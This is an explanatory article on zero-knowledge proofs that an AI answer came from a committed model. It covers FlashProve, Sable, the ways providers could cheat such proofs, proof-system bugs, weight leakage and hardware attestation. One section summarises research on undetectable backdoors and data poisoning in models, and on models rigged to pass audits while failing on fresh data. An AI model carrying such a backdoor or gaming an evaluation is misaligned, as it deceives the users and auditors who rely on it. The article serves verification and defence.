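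Song proves that this method always accepts an honest provider if the GPU's software keeps to its published limits on rounding error. Song assumes that it does, and tested this assumption on five models. The checks wrongly rejected none of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix products or the 1.96 million rows from other operations. The provider chooses the limits it commits to, but a public cap prevents it from choosing limits that are too loose.

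The checks cover only a sample, so Song guarantees only that less than a certain share of the computation is wrong. By default, this threshold is 50%. A provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still be accepted. Song defends the choice on the grounds that realistic cheating is cruder than this. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, for example, every block is wrong. A stricter threshold requires more samples, and proving takes correspondingly longer:

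| Threshold | Samples | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

The threshold applies separately to the prompt and the answer. Otherwise, a provider could read a 10,000-token prompt with the promised model, write a 500-token answer with a smaller one, and still meet the threshold, because writing the answer is only about 5% of the total computation.

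Local checks can also miss cheating that is consistent from one block to the next. Any matrix multiplied by a list of zeros gives zeros, so a block with an all-zero input passes. Song found that a provider could skip half the layers, record zeros for them, and save 38% of the computation, with only about 0.01% of the computation counted as wrong. FlashProve-Next now also counts a block as wrong if one of the blocks that feed into it, up to three steps back, fails its check. This raises the share counted as wrong to 38%, which is still below the default threshold. Song estimates that a more elaborate version could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, with only about 4% counted as wrong. Its effect on answer quality is unknown, and Song excludes it from the guarantee as too exotic.

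A provider can also skip some computation while staying within the rounding limits. In long texts, many earlier tokens affect the next one so little that leaving them out changes the result by less than a rounding error. On Qwen3-4B, Song measured possible savings of 12–15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more value for each attention result would reduce these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%.

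Song's 450-second proof for Qwen3-0.6B is 8 mebibytes and uses a weaker setting than the table's default. It checks 153 samples, chosen with a random seed from an outside source, and limits the chance of accepting a response outside the thresholds to about one in a million (2⁻²⁰). It caught all 14 kinds of cheating that Song tested. Before the first proof, the provider must also prove that its commitment to the weights is well formed, which took about an hour on a less powerful GPU.

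Song has not yet finished the argument that the version behind the 450-second result is zero-knowledge, so its proofs might reveal something about the weights. In a test on a live Qwen3-30B-A3B service, a proof took 1.49 seconds, but the sampled blocks of weights were public. FlashProve-Next has therefore shown that a proof can follow an ordinary floating-point service, but it has not yet shown this for a large model with secret weights.

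In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed proving floating-point operations exactly. They consider the gap between integer and floating-point models acceptable for proofs about a model's answers, but not for proofs about training, where the verifier wants to know that the developer performed a specific sequence of operations.

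The design relies on each floating-point operation having a single correct result once the order of operations is fixed. In BF16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 is always 256, and a proof can check both roundings. The developer would commit to intermediate values during training. If an auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it and use a zero-knowledge virtual machine with built-in support for BF16 and FP32 to prove that randomly chosen operations were correct. Activation functions are easy to check because a BF16 number has only 65,536 possible values, few enough for a lookup table.

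The second run has to reproduce the first exactly, so the developer must force its GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows the training of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. Fixing the order is much harder when several GPUs share each matrix product, because the available deterministic settings reduce the communication speed between GPUs by 64–89%. The complete system doesn't exist yet, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a working prototype would take about three years. They list 13 open problems and leave mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning for later.

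### Random choices of words

Most chatbots turn the scores into probabilities and draw a token at random, so they don't always pick the highest-scoring one. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for "yes", 30% for "no" and 10% for "maybe". The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" below 0.6, "no" from 0.6 to 0.9, and "maybe" above that, so a draw of 0.75 gives "no".

A provider that can choose this number can choose the answer, even if the weights, the prompt and the probabilities are all correct. A proof of a sampled answer therefore has to fix the random numbers too. Sable derives them from a seed, much like the one proposed for the visa lottery. The seed is a hash of the prompt, the weight commitment, the sampling settings and a random number sent by the customer. Checking the random choices adds almost nothing to the proving time. The provider could still refuse to answer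 until it received a seed it liked, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals, or reveal their number only after the provider has committed to answering.

FlashProve doesn't check sampling. Infobae reports that FlashProve's proofs assume deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, and that a randomly sampled reply may differ from what the proof covers. An ordinary chatbot reply would therefore fail the strict check wherever sampling picked a different token.

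Fixing the seed doesn't fix the answer if the service runs in floating point. If the software draws 0.5999 and a rounding difference moves the boundary between "yes" and "no" from 0.6 to 0.5998, "yes" becomes "no". FlashProve-Next commits to a secret sampling key and accepts any token that rounding could have produced from the resulting random numbers. Song calculates how much influence this gives the provider. Tokens are grouped into buckets of 32, and a token with probability *π* in a bucket with total probability *B* can be produced with a probability of at most about

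(1 + 2*δ*)*π* + *δB*,

where *δ* depends on the rounding error in the scores. Take a token with a probability of 1% in a bucket with 20%. If the software computes the scores in BF16, *δ* can be about 0.2, and the provider could raise the token's chance to 5.4%. With FP32 scores, *δ* is about 0.0025 and the limit is about 1.06%. For this reason, Song requires FP32 for this step.

Checking the sampling can also reveal honest mistakes. *DiFR* describes a bug that systematically prevented Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went unnoticed for weeks. A proof that covered only the weights and the scores would not have detected it.

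### What a failed proof reveals

Suppose a provider serves a floating-point model, proves an integer version of it, and reports an error whenever the two disagree. Whether they disagree depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so every success or failure gives the customer a little information about those numbers.

An attacker can use this to test a guess about a secret system prompt. Suppose the provider runs an openly available model. The attacker can run the same model with the guessed prompt and look for a question that produces a near tie between two tokens. If the guess is right, the provider's proof for this question should fail unusually often. If failures occur in 1% of attempts with the guessed prompt and never with any other, a correct guess has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in 300 attempts. Song proves more generally that if numerical differences cause any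 failures at all, an attacker can eventually use them to distinguish between two possible secrets.

The failures could also reveal something about other customers' requests. Rounding depends on the batch, so whether one customer's proof succeeds may depend on the other requests the GPU was processing at the same time.

An attacker can choose questions that cause failures, so a provider can't solve this by making failures rare on ordinary questions. The rounding limits in FlashProve-Next are meant to prevent all numerical failures for an honest provider. Song's target is at most one failure of any kind in about a million responses, even for prompts designed to cause failures. The system must reject any request it can't handle, using a public rule that doesn't depend on secret data.

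With Sable, numerical failures occur only on inputs for which the integer function is undefined. The model's weights are public, so a customer who doubts a reported failure can run the integer model on the same prompt and see whether it fails. If the weights were secret, the customer couldn't tell an honest failure from a provider's refusal to prove an answer that came from another model.

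## Can the proof system itself fail or leak the secret?

A proof system can also accept a false statement. Error limits such as Sable's 2⁻¹⁰³ hold only if the designers wrote down every necessary condition and the programmers implemented them all correctly. A provider that wanted to cheat would look for a mistake in the software before relying on such a small chance.

### A missing condition

The lender's range check writes the difference between score and threshold in 13 binary digits, and one condition forces each digit to be 0 or 1. If a programmer forgets that condition, the lender can prove that a failing applicant passed. For an applicant who scores 19, one point below the threshold, the lender sets the lowest "digit" to 2,130,706,432, which is the field's version of −1, and the other twelve to 0. The sum is still correct, so the check accepts it. The same method works for any failing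 score.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because every honest proof still passes. The mistake shows up only when somebody tries to cheat.

*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos et al., 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK software. Most were in the circuits, where developers write the conditions for a particular application, and the typical mistake was leaving a condition out. The underlying cryptography had far fewer vulnerabilities. Developers of AI proofs write many new conditions because each new type of neural network layer needs its own.

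### Numbers that wrap around

A condition can also be present but too weak, because an equation may hold in the finite field but be false for ordinary whole numbers. Solberg's system Sable is especially exposed because its prime is only about two billion, and one sum inside a language model can exceed 500 million before any further multiplication.

One of Solberg's examples comes from normalisation. Sable looks up the square root it has to divide by in a table that covers values from 16,384 to 65,535, so it first scales the sum of squares into that range. A sum of 130,050 is too large and has to be divided by 4. But a cheating provider could claim to have multiplied it by 16,384:

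130,050 × 16,384 = 2,130,739,200,

which is 32,767 more than the prime. In the field, the result is therefore 32,767, which lies in the table's range. The proof would treat the sum as about 2 instead of 130,050, and the model would continue with numbers about 255 times too large.

Sable prevents this with another range check, which lets a provider scale up a sum only if it is below 65,536. The largest permitted product is then about 1.07 billion, which is below the prime. Solberg applies the same principle throughout by giving every condition limits that keep both sides of its equation below the prime, so the equation holds in the field only if it holds for whole numbers.

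These limits are easy to get wrong. During Sable's development, before one limit was in place, a randomized search found false values that satisfied the equations. In another test, a forged proof changed every token that a small model generated. The finished verifier rejects this proof, but would accept it if one condition had the form used elsewhere in the system. Solberg's tests also corrupt each message of a valid proof in turn and check that the verifier rejects the result.

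The limits assume that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for public weights. If the weights are secret, the provider computes the commitment itself, so it should prove once per model that every weight is in range. Solberg estimates that this proof would take about 33 billion lookups, less than 5% of the number in one proof for a 16,384-token text, but has not built it.

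### Weaknesses in the Fiat–Shamir transform

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform, Sable's among them, usually treat the hash function as a *random oracle*, an ideal source that returns a fresh random number for every new input. But a real hash function is a public program that other programs can run.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this difference can let a false proof pass. They studied a popular proof system that combines GKR, the layer-by-layer method from the sumcheck family, with a commitment. For any hash function the system uses, they can construct a program for which the system accepts a proof of a false output. They can also rewrite an existing program so that it still computes the same results but allows a false proof. Cryptographers already knew of this weakness, but only in protocols they had designed to fail.

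The attack requires a specially constructed program, so a provider can't use it to forge proofs about a standard neural network that someone else has specified. The verifier should therefore get the program's description from a source other than the provider. In Solberg's design, a public registry supplies the weight commitment and a hash of all the model's constants and lookup tables. More caution is appropriate when the provider commits to its own secret program.

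One repair is to choose a hash function too complex for the proved program to compute. Arnon and Yogev proposed another in 2025. They modified the transform by adding a special computing puzzle, which is meant to block all attacks of this kind. Their security argument still relies on an idealised model of the hash function.

### Checking the security argument by computer

FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++. Help Net Security reports that the two gave the same result on every test proof, but the C++ verifier has no formal guarantee. Customers can run both when a lot depends on one answer.

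The prover has no formal guarantee either. This matters less for soundness, because the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover. But a faulty prover could fail to produce proofs for honest answers. It could also reveal secrets if it reused the random numbers that mask the weights, and its proofs could still pass every check.

Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare them by hand, and the developers provide an interactive visualizer to help.

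Other teams have checked components of STARKs. Math Inc.'s *Certifying the FRI protocol* contains an AI-assisted Lean proof that the FRI proximity test is secure as a mathematical protocol, with concrete error limits. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) checked software in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They translated parts of Plonky3, a toolkit for building STARKs, and of the virtual machine RISC Zero from the programming language Rust into Lean, then proved that those parts meet a specification. The eight parts include field arithmetic, FRI's folding step and the checking of Merkle trees.

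An AI prover completed two of the theorems, which limit how far FRI may fold a list in one round. Lean checks every proof, so it rejects any incorrect proof the AI writes. People still had to choose the specifications and prove the harder steps, such as the link between the folding code and the mathematical definition. The translation from Rust also has to be correct. Klaus and colleagues note that one of their two translation tools is known to change the meaning of some Rust code, and they avoided using such code.

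Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem states what people meant to prove. In October 2025, the company Succinct announced that Lean proofs covered 62 instructions of its virtual machine, SP1 Hypercube. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

One of the other theorems was empty because a copying error made it apply only when the same value was both 0 and 1. That never happens, so Lean accepted the theorem without any real argument. The theorems for four instructions that load two or four bytes from memory used a specification for loading a single byte. These theorems were also unfinished, and some other instructions had no theorem. An AI agent found the empty theorem and the wrong specifications after researchers told it to list every theorem with its assumptions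 and judge whether they were reasonable.

Ordinary testing had already exposed a different bug, which Succinct has since fixed. SP1's version of one jump instruction omitted a step, so the prover crashed on some valid programs. The Lean theorem for this instruction assumed that such cases never arose. Nobody could have used the bug to prove something false, but it could have stopped an honest prover from proving a correct result. The instruction with the empty theorem was implemented correctly, and Gunton reports that the intended theorem was easy to prove.

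Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one that made Lean accept a very short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1, including 4.29.1, which Song's 28 Lean files for FlashProve-Next use. Nothing suggests that these files exploit the bug, and running them again in a repaired version would show whether they do.

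*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reports that testing a verified file-compression program with huge numbers of odd inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that executes Lean programs. FlashProve's reference verifier is a Lean program, so anyone who uses it also relies on the runtime.

### What the provider gives away

A sound proof can still reveal secrets, and the simplest leak is deliberate. FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, so a competitor can see the number of layers and their widths. This reveals nothing new if the model's design is already public. Song aims to reveal only upper limits on the model's size, but the present version still shows the rough dimensions of an ordinary dense model, one without experts. The structure of a small rule may itself be sensitive. If the public program multiplies a secret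 weight by the applicant's postal code, applicants learn that the lender uses postal codes, though not how much they count.

According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof might also reveal information about the weights, and it left this risk out of the first version. For example, if a prover skipped multiplications by zero, it would finish sooner for a model with many zero weights. Song requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and any queueing not depend on secret data. A provider could come closer to meeting this requirement by doing the same amount of work for every request of a given size and releasing proofs on a fixed schedule.

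Combining requests in one proof can expose one customer's prompts and answers to another. If a provider puts four texts into one Sable proof, the verifier needs all four prompts and answers. Solberg therefore says such a batch should come from a single customer, or go to an auditor entitled to see everything in it.

### Commitments that wear out

The random numbers that mask a weight commitment protect it for only a limited number of openings. Suppose a provider hides the weight 5 by choosing a random number, 3, and committing to the line 5 + 3*x*. An opening at *x* = 1 gives 8. This reveals nothing about the weight, because any other weight could also give 8 with a different random number. A second opening, at *x* = 2, gives 11. Only one line passes through both points, so anyone who sees both openings can work out that the weight is 5.

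More random numbers allow more openings, but the provider has to choose the limit in advance. A FlashProve commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests, which is the "16 million" that Anthropic quotes. A provider that proved requests one at a time would reach the limit after 688,127 requests. A hundred GPUs producing full batches at FlashProve's measured speed would use up the commitment in 18 days, compared with almost five years for one GPU. The provider therefore has to keep a single count of batches across all its machines.

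Sable has no such protection. In its longest columns of weights, the encoded list consists of about 4.2 million groups of four entries, and each proof reveals 153 groups chosen at random. Because the code doubles the length of the list, any half of the entries is enough to calculate the rest. Allowing for repeats, that leads to Solberg's estimate of the number of proofs needed:

4,194,304 × ln 2 ÷ 153 ≈ 19,000.

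At 92.5 seconds per proof, a single GPU would give away a secret model's weights in about 20 days.

### Learning a rule from its answers

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the statement it proves, including the output. If the hidden rule is simple, an observer can sometimes reconstruct it from a handful of outputs.

Suppose a lender's only secret is a credit-score cutoff with 551 possible values. Someone who can submit applications with any score can always find the cutoff within ten applications by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. If the lender refuses, the cutoff is above that score, and if it approves, the cutoff is at or below it.

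The lender with three inputs is only slightly harder to copy. Its rule approves applicants when 3 × years in the job + 2 × months of savings − 5 × missed payments is at least 20, and each input runs from 0 to 10. An observer who knows this general form, but none of the four secret numbers, can vary one input at a time:

| Applications tried | What the lender does | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
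| Years in the job only, everything else 0 | Approves from 7 years | Weight between 2.86 and 3.33 |
| Months of savings only, everything else 0 | Approves only at 10 months | Weight between 2.00 and 2.22 |
| 10 years and 10 months, with missed payments added | Approves up to 6 missed payments | Weight between −5.9 and −4.1 |

The observer halves the range with each application, so each row takes at most four applications, or 12 in all. The weights in the table assume a threshold of 20. The observer can't learn the overall scale from any number of answers, and doesn't need it, because doubling the threshold and all the weights would give the same decisions.

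The observer can now predict that an applicant with eight years in the job, six months of savings and one missed payment will get the loan, and that one with five years in the job, three months of savings and two missed payments won't, because any weights in these ranges lead to those decisions. Only applicants near the boundary, such as the original one with (6, 4, 1), remain uncertain, and a few more tries would narrow the ranges further. If the lender also published each score, three applications would reveal the exact weights: (1, 0, 0) scores 3, (0, 1, 0) scores 2 and (0, 0, 1) scores −5.

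Real applicants can't freely choose their years of employment, but they can pool their results, and a fraudster can invent data. Proofs make it easier to infer the hidden rule from these results because they guarantee that all the answers came from the same rule. Without proofs, an observer couldn't be sure that the lender hadn't changed a weight partway through.

The lender's defences lie outside the proof system. The lender can verify applicants' data, limit the number of applications per person, and withhold scores. It can also change the rule, although a public log of commitments would reveal the change. A large language model has far too many weights to recover from a dozen answers, but a competitor can still train an imitation on its replies.

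### When somebody finds a flaw later

If researchers discover next year that a verifier fails to check a necessary condition, a proof from this year will no longer establish much by itself, because a cheating provider could have known about the flaw first. The answer that the proof covers may still be genuine.

The provider can often repair the damage, because the flaw usually affects the proof and not the commitment, which still fixes the same weights and keeps its original date. If the provider has kept the weights, the salt, the request, the answer and any random seed, it can rerun the integer model and produce a new proof with the corrected software. The same applies to a flaw in the Fiat–Shamir transform. A provider that can't produce the new proof should explain why. With FlashProve-Next, the provider would also need to keep the values it recorded while serving the answer, since a second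 floating-point run might not reproduce them. These records take up far more space than the text of the request and answer.

A weakness in the commitment is more serious. Suppose somebody learns in 2035 how to find two files with the same hash. New commitments made with that hash function would be worthless, because a provider could prepare two versions of its model with the same hash before committing. A commitment reliably dated to 2026 would probably still hold, since the provider would have to find a second file matching a hash it had already published, which is usually much harder. The provider could also renew the commitment with a stronger hash function while the old function was still safe, and prove that both commitments contain the same weights.

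A provider can't recall proofs that customers have downloaded, so anyone who kept them can use a newly discovered flaw to extract whatever secret information it exposes. Changing the commitment protects only later proofs. If the old proofs reveal the weights, the provider would have to replace the model to have secret weights again.

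## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

Even if the proof system has no flaws, a valid proof that an answer came from the approved model does not show that the answer is correct. A hospital can receive such a proof for an answer about a drug dose, and the dose can still be wrong. Ticong notes that a business that has confirmed a model's identity with FlashProve must separately evaluate its accuracy, safety and suitability.

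### An unchanged model can be a bad one

A commitment locks in everything in an artefact, including any faults, such as bias. If an intruder altered a model's weights the day before the provider computed the commitment, the altered weights become the official version.

Testing the artefact before committing to it will reveal many faults, but not necessarily all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can hide a defect in it that no practical test will find.

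Some planted defects are easier to uncover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies defects that an attacker introduces only through the labels on training examples. An inspector who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the condition that triggers such a defect. Those examples usually come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. The result doesn't cover the defects that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Verifiers of a zero-knowledge proof never see the weights, so a trusted party would have to do this inspection before vouching for the commitment.

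A developer could also prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this remedy would take considerably more work than the training itself. It also helps much less if the customer is paying for the developer's expertise and so can't specify the procedure.

*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proofs of identity do make quality checks more useful, because they show whether an earlier evaluation still applies to the running model. The commitment can also serve as a batch number. If one hospital finds that the model confuses two drugs, every other hospital whose proofs match the same commitment knows that its model has the same problem.

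### Tests that the provider has already seen

Once a provider has tied its test results to a commitment, it can't switch models after the test without detection, but it can still prepare a model specially for the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify that a secret model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. It showed that a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Another model treated men and women almost equally on the audit data, but on other data it gave a favourable decision to nearly everyone of one sex and nearly no one of the other.

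A valid proof could accompany either audit result, because the proof would cover only the audit data. An auditor can't safely assume that the provider hadn't seen these data before it committed to the model. Of nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because their designers allowed for public test sets. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the problem.

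The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random. The provider then proves how the committed model performs on them.

The auditor also needs enough cases. Suppose it wants an error rate of at most *t* and allows a margin *δ*, so the model passes if it gets no more than *t* + *δ* of the *n* test cases wrong. Luck and colleagues show that a model with a true error rate above *t* + 2*δ* then passes with a probability of at most

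2*e*^(−2*nδ*²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 2*e*⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, the model passes with up to 7% of its answers wrong, and the auditor can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 40,000 cases, the model passes with up to 6% wrong, and the auditor can be equally confident that the true rate is no higher than 7%.

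Proving this many cases takes a long time for a large language model. Help Net Security reports a speed of 110 tokens per second for FlashProve. At that speed, 10,000 cases of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one GPU, and 40,000 would take more than four days. The auditor also needs new cases for each new version, because the provider has seen the old ones.

Even a properly run audit measures only average performance on cases like those in the test. A model with a 5% error rate overall could be wrong about most patients with a rare disease. The method is also hard to apply to privacy, which depends on training data that the provider chooses.

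### A large model doesn't guarantee a lot of work

A proof of inference shows that the provider has numbers that satisfy the model's equations, but not how it found them. Similarly, Anna's sudoku proof convinces Ben that she has a solution, but he can't tell from it whether she solved the puzzle herself or copied the answer from the newspaper. Someone can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 with 99 additions, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give 5,050, and a proof that this total is correct would be equally valid either way.

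*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can advertise a large model and give valid proofs for it while doing only the computation of a much smaller one.

The proofs are still sound in this case, and customers receive exactly the committed model's answers. Only the advertised size is misleading, which matters if customers pay more for a larger model or if a regulation depends on the number of parameters. The guarantee is easy to misunderstand. For example, Gong and colleagues quote a glossary from the cryptocurrency site CoinGecko that says such certificates verify details like a model's size.

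Researchers disagree about how much a provider would gain by exaggerating its model's size. Gong and colleagues argue that even a modest exaggeration could save a large service a meaningful amount of money. The conference reviewers who accepted their paper called the motive weak, because many users judge a model by its answers. Users might notice a large exaggeration from the quality of the answers, and a small one might save little money. The provider also has to prove the equations of the full advertised model, so exaggerating its size makes every proof take more computation.

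Gong and colleagues consider behavioural tests, protected hardware and further proofs about the weights, but none fully solves the problem. The attack applies only to secret weights that no independent party has vouched for, so a trusted party could look for it by examining the weights before approving the commitment. A customer can also avoid the issue by paying for test results tied to the commitment rather than for the number of parameters.

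### The rest of the service

A proof covers only the parts of an answer that it checks. If a FlashProve proof checks only the token after a 200-word reply, it may show only that the model would end the reply with a full stop. The provider could have written the 200 words by hand. A customer who wants to rely on the whole reply needs a proof that checks every token.

Even then, the model is usually only one part of a service. Suppose a bank's customer asks a chatbot whether she can withdraw her savings early without paying a penalty. A program called a router decides which of the bank's models should answer. Retrieval software finds a passage in the bank's terms and conditions and adds it to the question. The model writes an answer, and a filter decides whether to send it. If the committed program contains only the model, the proof leaves several things open:

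- **Routing.** The bank could send its wealthiest customers to a better model. Everyone would still receive a valid proof for the model that answered them.
- **Retrieval.** The software might have found last year's terms. The proof would show that the approved model gave this answer when it received the outdated passage.
- **Tools.** If the model looks up the customer's balance in a database, the balance may be wrong. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next guarantees.
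- **Filtering.** If the filter blocks the answer and sends a standard apology, the model didn't write the apology, so a proof about the model can't explain why the customer received it.

The bank can bring some of these parts into the proof. Proving a router that follows a simple rule takes little computation, as with the lender's formula. For retrieval, the bank can commit to its current terms in a Merkle tree and prove that the passage came from that tree, but to show that it was the most relevant passage, the bank would also have to prove the search. A database operator can sign each result so that the bank can't alter it, but the signed balance could still be wrong. If the filter is a second model with its own commitment, the bank could also prove that the filter blocked the answer.

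Changes to the finished reply are easier to detect. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the verification protocol CommitLLM with LambdaClass, lists editing the finished reply and using the wrong weights as separate risks. A customer can detect such edits by checking a zero-knowledge proof of the whole reply against the text she received.

The data that go into a decision can also be wrong. If a credit bureau has confused two people with the same name, the lender's formula will refuse the wrong person and the proof will still be valid. The applicant can at least dispute the data, because they know which data the proof used. A proof also doesn't show what people do with an output. A loan officer can turn down an applicant whom the system approved, and the proof of the approval will still be valid.

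### Checking a random sample

When a provider can't afford to prove every answer, an auditor can demand proofs for a random sample. Call an answer *false* if it did not come from the committed model, and let *f* be the share of false answers. One randomly chosen answer is genuine with probability 1 − *f*. If the auditor makes *k* independent choices, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false answer is therefore

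1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 5% of the answers are false, 90 checks catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99%. The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so 90 checks are enough whether the service gives ten thousand answers a day or ten million. But the number of checks rises quickly as false answers become rarer:

| Share of false answers | Checks needed for a 99% chance of catching one |
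|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| One in a million | About 4.6 million |

If the provider changes the answer for one person in a million, 90 checks have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finding the change. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that random tests of a model's quality also miss bad behaviour on rare inputs.

A provider that gives false answers at least 5% of the time has at most a 1% chance of passing all 90 checks. One that gives false answers 0.5% of the time has about a 64% chance. Passing therefore doesn't mean that the provider is honest with 99% probability.

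The formula depends on two conditions. First, the provider must commit to its answers before anyone chooses which ones to check. For example, it could put each day's requests and answers into a Merkle tree, with a salt for every entry, and publish the top hash at midnight. Each customer would receive the few hashes that connect their answer to the top hash, so they could tell if the provider had omitted or changed it.

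Second, the provider must not be able to predict or influence the choice. The auditor could choose using a public lottery draw held after midnight. Deriving the choice from the published hash alone would be risky because, as with the Fiat–Shamir transform, the provider could keep changing a salt until it got a favourable hash. With 5% false answers and 90 checks, about one attempt in a hundred would succeed.

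More checks can compensate for this, and Song's design uses them when it samples the computation behind a single response. If half of the pieces in a group are bad, the probability that 105 checks all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴¹. The bank's auditor would need about 1,420 checks instead of 90 to get the same protection when only 5% of the answers are false.

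An auditor can also concentrate on the answers that matter most. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are refusals, and 50 of the refusals are false. Only 0.05% of all decisions are false, so 90 checks spread over all of them have a 4.4% chance of finding one. If the auditor makes all 90 checks among the refusals, where 5% are false, the chance is 99%. Checking only refusals wouldn't detect false approvals, which need their own sample.

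None of this protects someone whom the provider singles out, so the provider should prove every decision that could seriously harm the person it concerns. This is easy for a small rule like the lender's, but with a large model, the number of decisions determines whether it is practical. A hospital that needed proofs for 5,000 answers a day, each with a text of 1,024 tokens, could produce them with FlashProve in about 13 hours on one GPU, and they would take up about 94 gigabytes.

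Somebody also has to define in advance which decisions count as serious, such as every loan refusal and every recommended dose. If the provider could decide case by case, it could classify the one answer it had changed as trivial.

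## When do other methods serve better, and who uses any of them?

A zero-knowledge proof suits a verifier who isn't allowed to see the weights and has no reason to trust the provider's machines. Many verifiers can use a check that takes much less computation because there is someone they trust. A hospital, for example, may be willing to trust the chip maker or an auditor who holds a copy of the weights. Whichever method the hospital uses, it still has to learn from a reliable source which model was approved.

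### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation begins when a machine starts up. Each program computes the hash of the next one before handing over control, and a security chip adds that hash to a running record:

new record = *H*(old record, hash of the next program).

Software can extend the record but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final record depends on which programs started and in what order. To check the machine, a verifier sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the record, using a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key is genuine. The verifier then compares the record with the one the approved software should produce.

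After that, the machine runs the model normally. The extra work is mostly encrypting data as it enters and leaves the protected area, which usually slows a large model by a few per cent. FlashProve, by comparison, needs about 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing. Attestation also works with floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and long conversations, and keeps the weights secret.

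Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that the company worked out with the security firm Pattern Labs:

1. Anthropic stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. A server starts a small program, the loader, in a virtual machine separate from the rest of its software. A security chip called a trusted platform module measures each stage of the start-up.
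3. A keyserver compares the measurement with the expected one and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The loader decrypts the weights and the customer's request, passes them to the processor that runs the model, and returns the result in encrypted form.

Most of the serving software stays outside the protected part, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it.

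Anthropic intended this design, which it called a sketch, to protect the weights from thieves and customers' data from outsiders. To show customers that the model hasn't changed, the loader would also have to check the weights against a published hash, as Tinfoil's software does, and sign each answer. Customers would have to trust the keyserver too. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties approve the code and run their own keyservers.

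Not every AI processor supports this kind of protection yet, so Anthropic would rely on the owners of its data centres for physical security. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current implementations typically don't suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks that extracted secrets from chips with these protections. An attacker who has a chip's signing key can sign a false record, and the verifier can't tell that signature from a real one. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* points out this limit in the company OPAQUE's scheme, which keeps a model's weights encrypted until the customer's hardware passes attestation. According to noze, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the scope of its H100 protections.

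How much this matters depends on who might cheat. An intruder working over the internet can't attach a probe to the memory, so attestation is a good defence for a provider worried about its own servers being hacked. It is weaker against the provider itself, which may own the building and have months to work on the chips. A reseller that rents machines in someone else's data centre falls in between, since it would need the operator's help to reach the hardware.

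### Rerunning the model

An auditor who holds the weights can run the model again. This takes much less computation than producing the answer did, because the auditor, like a prover, can process the finished text in one pass. At the speeds Solberg measured, a GPU would need about half a second to rerun a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer, compared with about 21 seconds to produce the answer.

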